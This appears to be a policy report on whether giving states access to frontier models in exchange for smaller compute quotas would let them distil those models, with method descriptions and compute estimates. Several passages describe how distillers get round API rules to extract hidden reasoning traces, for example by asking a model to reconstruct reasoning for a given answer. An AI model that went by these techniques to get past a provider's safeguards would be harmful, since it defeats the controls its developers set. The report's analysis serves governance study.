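# Distillation risk when frontier model access is offered to compensate lower compute quotas

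## The proposed exchange: a smaller compute quota for access to leading models

Building large AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. Compute comes from specialised chips that governments can count, and several researchers have proposed international agreements to cap it. Such an agreement could give each state a compute quota, which might limit its number of chips, the size of its clusters, or the compute used in each training run. States with small quotas would want something in return, possibly access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which other states would go on building. The problem is that a state could use the answers it receives to train its own model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

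Suppose state A keeps ten units of compute, and state B accepts one in exchange for A's promise that B's ministries, companies and universities may use A's best models. If A needs three months to train a new model on all ten units, B would need thirty months to do the same training on its one unit, and by then A would have newer models. But B's engineers could save the answers they get from A's model (the teacher) and train their own model (the student) on them. B's model may then be much better than one unit of compute would otherwise allow, even though B has added no chips.

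No treaty yet includes this exchange. The evidence about distillation comes from companies that sell access to their models and from users who evaded those companies' rules. Unlike those companies' users, a treaty partner would have a right to the service. A company can close a suspicious customer's account with little harm to itself, but if A cut off B's access, it would be withdrawing what B received for accepting a smaller compute quota.

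### What a quota can limit

Chips are the simplest thing to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system governments could use, in which each advanced chip would carry a unique identifier, a registry would record every transfer, and auditors would make random checks along the chain from factory to data centre. Reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start the registry. A cap on chips restricts nearly everything a state can do with AI, because the same chips train new models and run finished ones.

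An agreement could instead limit the size of a cluster, a group of chips that work together on one task. Belfield discusses restricting chips' networking so that their owner could not connect enough of them for frontier training. A state could then own many chips for running models without being able to train the largest ones.

A FLOP limit caps the number of arithmetic operations used in a single training run, which is a measure of the run's size. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. By 2024 regulators had settled on roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny. For distillation, it matters that the operations A used to train the teacher count only towards A's run, even when B trains a student on the teacher's answers.

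Belfield acknowledges that all of these limits assume progress will continue to come mainly from more compute, and that they would be "much less motivating" if large algorithmic improvements broke the link between compute and capability. Belfield also expects chip controls to encourage workarounds, including smuggling and methods that need less compute. Distillation is one of these lower-compute methods, and API access would supply the model outputs it depends on.

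### Why API access looks like good compensation

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on its owner's servers and receive text in return. The customer usually pays by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, which is roughly three quarters of an English word. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on the owner's servers. Anyone who holds the weights can run and modify the model.

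The exchange lets A give B the use of a model without handing over the model itself. A can refuse requests, log them, slow the service or stop it. B can use a working model at once. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the advantages of shared access include sparing the recipient the full cost of research and letting local developers build applications. Access would also be new for some states. In January 2025, according to the report, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China, Russia and Iran from the countries they served.

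API access also frees some of B's own quota for training, including the training of a student, unless the agreement charges the service to that quota. Suppose B would otherwise spend half its unit running models for its own population. The thirty-month training run would then take sixty months. If A's servers serve that population instead, B can train with the full unit. An agreement would have to specify whether the service counts against B's quota and whether the chips that serve B still count against A's ten units.

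How much the access is worth depends on what B could obtain without it. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the Centre's report under the same title, point out that benefit sharing may be redundant where markets spread AI anyway, citing the wide use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the supplier's permission. A state with strong developers of its own gains even less. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) cites a US Commerce Department estimate from earlier that year that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. For China, then, access would provide models some months ahead of its own, and that gain would have to outweigh what China lost by accepting a lower quota.

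The supplier's power to stop the service is also B's main reason to distrust the offer. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could go back on their commitments and leave recipients more dependent than before. A recipient that fears this has a motive to distil even if it doesn't want to overtake anyone, since a student model on its own servers would keep working after a cut-off. The obvious remedy is a ban on training competing models, which A would want precisely because it restricts their development, but Dennis and colleagues give such restrictions as an example of a condition that could stop a recipient from building independent capability.

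### Who has proposed what

Much of the literature concerns benefit sharing in general, where the recipient gives nothing up. Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for it into growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of leading states. The growth motive supports subsidies and lower prices. A year of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, for instance, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. A cheaper subscription would help people there without requiring any restraint from their governments.

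Offering access in return for restraint belongs with the geopolitical motives for sharing AI's benefits. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, following the example of Atoms for Peace, the US programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. Their discussion of races between states is closer still to B's bargain. If the promise of benefits is credible, a trailing state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by racing. But they also warn, drawing on formal models of such races, that sharing a technology can narrow the gap between the leader and the trailing state, and so tempt the trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Access to leading models could narrow the gap in this way if the trailing state used it for distillation.

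In one variant of the bargain, the United States would give its allies monitored access to private frontier models, and the allies would act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. Rivals might receive narrower models, built for defensive purposes, if they halted certain high-risk development. The supplier could adjust such an offer by choosing how general the model is, how many generations it lags behind the best one and how fast it runs. A model two generations old is less useful for distillation, but it also compensates less for a smaller compute quota.

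In Belfield's more detailed proposal, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together on one large cluster. Users in member states could reach the finished model through the project's API. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state, which could adapt the model to particular uses and offer API access within the country. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually to no one else, so members would largely give up separate frontier training. This proposal resembles the case of A and B more than the others do, but Belfield designed it for allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and judges that admitting an adversary would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. Elsewhere in the paper, the reward for joining an agreement is access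 to advanced chips, which cannot compensate a state for a low chip quota because the extra chips would undo the quota.

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, does include China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards systems far smarter than humans. The coalition would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft, and monitor chip use. To attract other states, it could offer benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", which could mean chips, hosted models or both. The same training ceiling would apply to every member, whereas A and B have unequal quotas. Members could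 still try to distil models that existed before the treaty, but none could lawfully train a much larger teacher. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

### What the recipient ends up holding

These proposals use "access" for arrangements that leave very different things in the recipient's hands. The table compares three of them.

| Form of access | Where the weights are | What the recipient still has if the supplier ends the service |
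|---|---|---|
| Text-only API | On the supplier's servers | The answers it has saved |
| API with fine-tuning | On the supplier's servers, with an adapted copy for the customer | The answers it has saved, including those from the adapted copy |
| Locally hosted weights | On a licensed entity's servers in the recipient state | The model itself, if the host refuses to delete it |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. When a supplier offers it through an API, the customer uploads examples and the supplier trains an adapted copy on its own chips. B would gain a model better suited to its purposes, and the extra training would count against A's quota. The adapted copy could also serve as a more specialised teacher for distillation. A would learn from B's uploaded examples which abilities B wanted to improve.

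Local hosting is a larger concession. Belfield sees advantages in speed and efficiency when several countries run the model themselves, but adds that inspectors would have to watch the licensed entities for copying of the weights and for fine-tuning that produced dangerous capabilities. The supplier would no longer see the requests, so it could not count or filter them without equipment or inspectors in the recipient state. Local hosting also needs chips in that state. Either it uses up B's one unit, or the agreement grants B additional chips and someone would have to verify that B used them only to run models. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose starts by distinguishing between running existing models and training new ones, and at first it would require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips.

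Belfield compares the transfer of weights to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. The comparison fits weights better than answers. A reactor uses up its fuel, and inspectors can measure what remains, but saved answers take up little space, and B can copy them freely and train on them as often as it likes.

Of the three arrangements, a text-only API gives B the least, so a cautious supplier would naturally choose it. B can still use it to build up a collection of answers. According to Dennis and colleagues, such a collection is valuable because producing large amounts of high-quality synthetic data (data generated by AI systems) requires access to powerful models. They treat data and model access as separate things to share, but an API that returns thousands of good answers provides both.

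### Model access in the US-China talks of 2026

The exchange would matter most between the United States and China, whose governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates the previous official dialogue to May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

By then a Chinese think tank had already asked for access to a frontier model, Claude Mythos, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of its US developer, Anthropic, had refused (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Their commentary for the Brookings Institution, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, traces the revival of the talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic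 shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The episode shows that Chinese institutions want such access, but it did not test the exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander mention no offer of restraint in return, and a think tank could not have bound its government to one.

MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could make good use of the latest US models for cyber defence, but they want to keep access to those models off the agenda of the talks. One reason is political. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States, where the government in June issued an export-control order on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. They also want the talks to be a place for experts to compare methods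 for testing models and reducing risks, without any quid pro quo, such as better chips for China in return for limits on its open-weight models. Their argument covers only these talks, and they leave room for separate regulatory cooperation or talks on export controls. They do not examine whether model access could compensate for a compute limit.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, raises the more basic objection that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. His chief example is the 2024 meeting, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same meeting as a mismatch of delegations that better planning could have avoided. One meeting is too little evidence to choose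 between these readings. McGuire recommends a dialogue confined to safety, together with tighter export controls that could widen the US lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that a large lead would give China a reason to negotiate seriously. On that reasoning, offering model access early would weaken the US position if it helped China catch up.

Distillation was already a US grievance going into the September talks. That month, according to The Straits Times, the US government had accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models; the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue under Trump, and Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the summit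 agenda. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists the results that the White House announced: a continuing dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

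In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither account mentions an offer of model access, though officials may have discussed one in private. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The United States therefore already limits China's compute unilaterally, without offering access to frontier models as compensation.

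## How distillation through an API works and how much compute it takes

To distil A's model, B's engineers need questions to send it, somewhere to store the answers, and a base model to train on them. A base model has completed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. In the next stage, post-training, its developer teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. API access to A's model lets B do part of its post-training on answers that A's chips produced.

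The best-documented example is DeepSeek's distillation of its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company, while training a large reasoning model called R1, assembled about 800,000 worked examples, most of them written by an intermediate version of the model. It then fine-tuned much smaller open-weight models on these examples. Because DeepSeek owned the teacher, it faced no usage limits and could read everything the teacher wrote. A customer with API access would follow the same steps but would usually see less of the teacher's output.

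### From prompts to a trained student

The prompts largely determine what the student can learn. Of DeepSeek's 804,745 samples, about 395,000 are mathematics and 211,000 are programming, fields where a computer can often check the answer. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, says such datasets usually contain around a million prompts. He writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding the prompts is now often the hardest part, especially when each one needs a software environment where the student can later practise the task. The teacher can also help produce prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers who wanted its Claude models to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for later training.

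Promised access would make this step easier than it is for a covert distiller. B's ministries, hospitals and companies would send A's model real questions every day, and B could keep every question and answer if it routed them through a national gateway.

Next, B collects the answers. For hard problems the most useful part is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. DeepSeek's mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens and its general ones about 1,400, and much of the difference is working. Commercial providers now mostly hide or summarise these traces. Lambert reports that distillers get round the API's intended behaviour to obtain them, and thinks the data would be very hard to train on otherwise. Anthropic describes one technique, in which distillers show Claude a finished answer and ask it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have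 led to it. DeepSeek's results apply to a distiller with full traces, but B might have to work from summaries.

B might not want the strongest teacher. Lambert notes that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty switching their training recipes to the strongest available models, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher. Offering B an older model may therefore protect A less than the model's lower capability suggests.

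Filtering comes next. DeepSeek's engineers sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, which is called rejection sampling. They checked some answers with fixed rules and used another of their models, DeepSeek-V3, to judge others against reference answers. They also removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and they added some 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. B would likewise have to request more answers than it finally used.

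A narrow skill needs far less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) paired past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with solutions from R1. It used the solutions unfiltered, although only 85.4% were correct. A student with 32 billion parameters, trained on fewer than 1,000 examples, outperformed models that other groups had trained from the same base by trial and error on tens of thousands of prompts.

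B then fine-tunes its base model on the stored answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a prompt and the answer so far and predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's token more probable. DeepSeek went through its samples two or three times. A developer that wants a competitive model then continues with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on how its attempts at tasks are scored. DeepSeek found that a distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat one of the same size trained with reinforcement learning alone, but concluded that further progress would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Lambert likewise describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process that goes on to include more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.

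### Probabilities and sampled text

Distillation originally used more than the teacher's answers. In Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. A network first computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each option i, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

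T is the temperature. At its normal value of 1, a confident teacher may give nearly all the probability to one option. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that differences among the unlikely options become large enough to influence training. The student computes its own probabilities pᵢ at the same temperature and minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

L_soft = − Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

If the correct answers are available, the student can train on them too, with less weight than the teacher's outputs. The gradients from L_soft shrink as 1/T², so Hinton and his co-authors multiply L_soft by T² to keep the balance between the two losses steady when they change the temperature.

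The probabilities a teacher gives to unlikely options carry information about how it generalises. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of an image classifier that may see only a tiny chance that a BMW is a garbage truck, but a chance still many times greater than that of its being a carrot. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. When every 3 was removed from the student's training examples, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test after a single bias value was corrected. It had learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when it looked at other digits.

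A language model makes the same kind of prediction for each token, choosing among all the tokens in its vocabulary. But *EvoOPD* (2026) notes that services such as GPT and Gemini generally return only text. B would see which token the teacher chose at each position and nothing about the alternatives. It can still minimise the following loss, averaged over the stored answers:

L_text = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

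Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token. According to *SODA* (2026), this is the standard way to distil proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how the two losses are related. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities q over complete answers:

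L_seq = − Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

The sum has a term for every possible answer, which is too many to compute. But it equals the average of −log p(y | x) over answers drawn from the teacher, so training on sampled text approximates it. Kim and Rush, who were compressing translation systems, used only the best answer they could find by searching the teacher's outputs. In one language pair, that answer had on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The resulting student still lost little quality, and it ran ten times faster than its teacher.

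With enough unfiltered samples at a temperature of 1, text would lead the student towards the same probabilities, but B gets less information per token. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 20%, the full probabilities include both figures, whereas each sampled answer contains only one word. B would need many samples to estimate the proportions, and a word with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once in a million samples.

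Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" strictly means training on full probabilities, and puts DeepSeek's distilled models in that category. But DeepSeek's own account describes fine-tuning on text samples, so those models show what a developer can do with text alone, provided that the text includes the reasoning.

### The teacher as grader

A second weakness of training on stored answers is that the student practises continuing from the teacher's words, but in use it must continue from its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to go on. Errors can then compound over a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of steps. The survey cites an earlier result on imitation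 learning, which shows that if the student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's path, its total error over a sequence of T steps can in the worst case grow in proportion to εT².

The remedy is to have the student write its own answers and train it on scores for them. With API access, B can use the teacher as the grader by sending it each answer with a list of criteria. The teacher returns a score, which B uses as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude in this way. Lambert doubts that this achieved much, because there were few samples, grading by a model is messy, and a developer cannot afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout training. An agreement that supplied cheap or free access would weaken the objection about cost but not the one about messy grading.

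The number of requests depends on how many attempts the student model makes during training. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a small example, a search agent with 9 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning for 100 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight attempts per prompt. If a teacher model had graded every attempt once, it would have received 12,800 requests, which would be hard to notice among those of a national user base. Runs for larger and more general models need many more.

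B can also replace the teacher with a grader of its own. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected 200,000 text answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained a second network, a discriminator D, to tell them from the student's. The discriminator minimises

− log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as D scores the teacher's answer further above the student's. The student, meanwhile, learns to write answers that D scores highly. The two have to train together. When the experimenters froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With joint training the method beat plain fine-tuning in chat tests that GPT-4o scored. After the initial collection it needed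 no further answers from the teacher, even though the student went on practising for two more passes through the 200,000 prompts.

Other methods obtain the teacher's standards in written form. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses rubrics, which are lists of criteria drawn from the teacher's text. A grader marks the student's latest answers against these criteria. In *EvoOPD*, the teacher reads the student's attempts and writes diagnoses and corrections. Both methods work through an API that returns only text.

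A much cheaper form of practice, on-policy distillation in its usual version, does not. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reports how probable it would have found each token. For a token yₜ that follows the text cₜ, training uses the ratio

rₜ = log [p_teacher(yₜ | cₜ) / p_student(yₜ | cₜ)]

and makes the token more likely if rₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Reinforcement learning often gives the student one score for a whole answer, whereas this gives it a score for every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching the reasoning performance of reinforcement learning at a fraction of its cost. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, gives the figures for one mathematics model as 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) against 17,920.

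The basic version needs only one number per token from the teacher. As Song and Zheng point out, a negative score marks the student's token as a bad choice but doesn't identify a better one, which requires the teacher's probabilities for other tokens. If an API returned even the single number for text a customer submitted, B could train far more efficiently than on text alone.

| Method | What the teacher must supply | Does a text-only API suffice? |
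|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Answers, preferably with reasoning traces | Yes |
| Teacher as grader | A mark or comment on each student attempt | Yes, with a request for each attempt |
| Discriminator | A stored set of answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation with token scores | The probability of each token the student wrote | No |
| Matching full probabilities | The probability of every token in the vocabulary | No |

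Developers already use the token-score method with their own teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe training specialists in separate fields and then combining their skills in one student. Solar's student learned from twelve specialists. An outside teacher might be a poor match for the student even if it revealed its probabilities, because training in the *MOPD* (2026) experiments was stable only when teacher and student shared the same origin. B could get round this in two stages. It would first fine-tune a copy of its own base model for each field on A's text answers, then use those copies as teachers. A would supply only text, and the second stage would run entirely on B's chips.

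### The arithmetic

A standard estimate of the compute in a training run is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and training requires about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. This count excludes the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which adds little for answers of a few thousand tokens but can double the total compute for transcripts of more than 100,000.

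Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 used about 4 billion tokens of data, from 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on this data for one pass takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek used two or three passes, which would take roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total.

Epoch's larger figure is 100 billion tokens, which it estimates MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected from Claude without permission. Epoch assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each, and takes the tokens per exchange from a guess by Lambert. Training the same student on all of these tokens would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A government with promised access might collect more because it would not have to hide, or less if the agreement capped its use.

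The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be hard for a distiller to work within because its limits are low. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training runs, so the rules cover distillation. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Above that, the developer must hand over its code and training data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement, and bans all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must keep them in a monitored facility.

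By the draft's figures, an H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Training runs fall well short of this rated speed. At 40% utilisation, the 16 chips perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and finish the smaller job in 34 hours and the larger one in 35 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, which assumes nearly full speed. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 18 days.

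The table adds a much larger student, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, to show how the result depends on size.

| Student and data | Training FLOP, one pass | 16 H100s at 40% | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 days | No approval needed |
| 32 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 35 days | Monitored |
| 405 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 1 × 10²² | 18 days, but too large for their memory | At the monitoring threshold |
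| 405 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10²³ | 15 months, but too large for their memory | Banned |

For the 32-billion-parameter student, monitoring begins at about 52 billion tokens. B's engineers could filter out half of a 100-billion-token collection and train on the rest, staying just below the threshold. They could also divide the data between two runs, unless the agreement required successive runs on the same model to be added together. If they did enter the monitored range, inspectors could search the training data for A's answers.

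Scher and colleagues set the post-training ban at 10²³ FLOP to prevent large modifications of existing open-weight models, which they think cannot feasibly be withdrawn from use. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model changes when a much stronger model supplies its training data. The smaller job uses less than a hundredth of that limit. Training on the 1,000 competition problems, at the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics samples, would take 16 H100s about three minutes per pass.

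### Whether extraction needs advanced chips

A distiller can collect a model's answers with ordinary computers, because the supplier's chips generate the answers and the distiller only sends requests and saves text. Ten million requests spread over three months average little more than one a second, and 100 billion tokens of English text take up roughly half a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Anthropic, which supports US controls on chip exports, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips", but that reason is wrong if taken literally.

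Training a student model of moderate size on the answers takes few AI chips. At the same 40% utilisation, each pass takes about 540 H100-hours for the 4-billion-token job and about 13,500 for the 100-billion-token job. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, a pass costs about $1,100 for the smaller job and $27,000 for the larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 to buy in 2025. Export controls or quotas that leave a country with thousands of chips will not prevent training on this scale.

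Anthropic's argument is stronger for large students. In a common set-up, training needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights and the quantities used to adjust them. A 32-billion-parameter student needs about 510 gigabytes, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but training it this way would require holding all of them in memory, which would take more than 10 terabytes, or over 130 H100s. Methods that train a small set of added weights need much less memory. DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1, which it built on V3. Chips also limit how much a distiller can do after fine-tuning, and Anthropic's argument is strongest for that later work.

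### What distillation does not save

Training the base model takes by far the most compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the smaller distillation job and about 150 times the larger. B can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. If companies stopped publishing weights, B would have to start each new student from an ageing base model or use its own quota to train a better one.

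Experiments also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI finds that they account for most of AI companies' compute use, and that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. API answers can shorten the search for good training data, but B's engineers would still have to test which answers help, in what mixture and with which settings, and each test is a separate training run.

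Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the total compute. *Glasseek* used about 240 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating the data for R1's fine-tuning, 41,000 training R1, and 101,000 training R1-Zero, a forerunner trained by reinforcement learning alone. If the data came through an API, most of the 5,000 GPU-hours of work would be done on the supplier's chips, but the developer would still have to do most of the rest. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important to the finished model as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

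Under the MIRI draft, these later stages would face far more scrutiny than the distillation. DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same rated speed as H100s for this arithmetic. If they ran at 40% of that speed, R1-Zero took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the level at which the draft bans post-training, and R1 took about 6 × 10²². Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than that because much of the time goes to generating the model's attempts. Even at 10% utilisation, both runs would have exceeded the monitoring threshold.

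Finally, once trained, a student model needs chips to serve its users. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose B's student has 32 billion parameters and 100 million people each use it for 10,000 tokens a day. Serving them would take 6 × 10²² FLOP a day, more than three times the total compute of the larger distillation run. That would occupy at least 1,900 H100s at 40% utilisation.

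### Which quotas bind on a distiller

A limit on the FLOP in each training run barely restricts distillation. The larger job uses one five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which regulators have tended to start extra scrutiny, and even the MIRI draft would only monitor it. To cover the smaller job, an agreement would have to monitor runs below 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s reach in a day and a half. Inspectors would then have to review a lot of ordinary commercial fine-tuning. A per-run limit does restrict training a new base model, and at the MIRI draft's level it may also restrict reinforcement learning.

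Limits on cluster size constrain the training of large student models, mainly by limiting memory, but not moderately sized ones. Developers may be able to get around the limits even for large models. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a developer could train models well above the draft's threshold by linking many clusters, each below the 16-H100 limit, over ordinary internet connections.

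A quota on the total number of chips is harder to get around, because base models, experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users all draw on the same stock. But distillation would use very little of that stock. In the example of states A and B, B's one unit of compute could complete a frontier training run in thirty months. If that run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, B's chips perform about 10²³ FLOP a day, and the 100-billion-token distillation job would occupy them for about four hours. If A's servers handled everyday use, B could spend most of its remaining capacity on experiments and reinforcement learning on the student.

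## How much capability a distilled model gains

Distillation can probably shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but not eliminate it, according to a tentative guess in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The evidence is thin, and people who build models disagree about how much distillation still matters.

A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If B's engineers train on answers from A's model and need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level that would otherwise take 3 × 10²⁴, their gain is 3. Dividing the ratio of A's compute to B's by this gain gives the effective compute ratio, so 10 to 1 becomes about 3.3 to 1. Measuring the gain properly would require training two large models with equal compute, only one of them on a stronger model's answers, and comparing them on many kinds of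 task. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment at frontier scale, so the estimates rest on smaller models and on comparisons between companies.

### DeepSeek's students by size

Epoch's main evidence is the student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The table shows R1 and four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems that are easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

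| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores only 1.5 points lower than the 32-billion one on MATH, but 13 points lower on GPQA and 17 lower on AIME. If both base models were trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one took less than a quarter of the pre-training compute. The smallest student solves five in six of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

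Epoch also compared the distilled models with models trained without a teacher. An ordinary model needs several times more pre-training compute to match the distilled models' GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times more to match their MATH scores. Epoch finds this difference suspicious and warns against relying on either benchmark alone.

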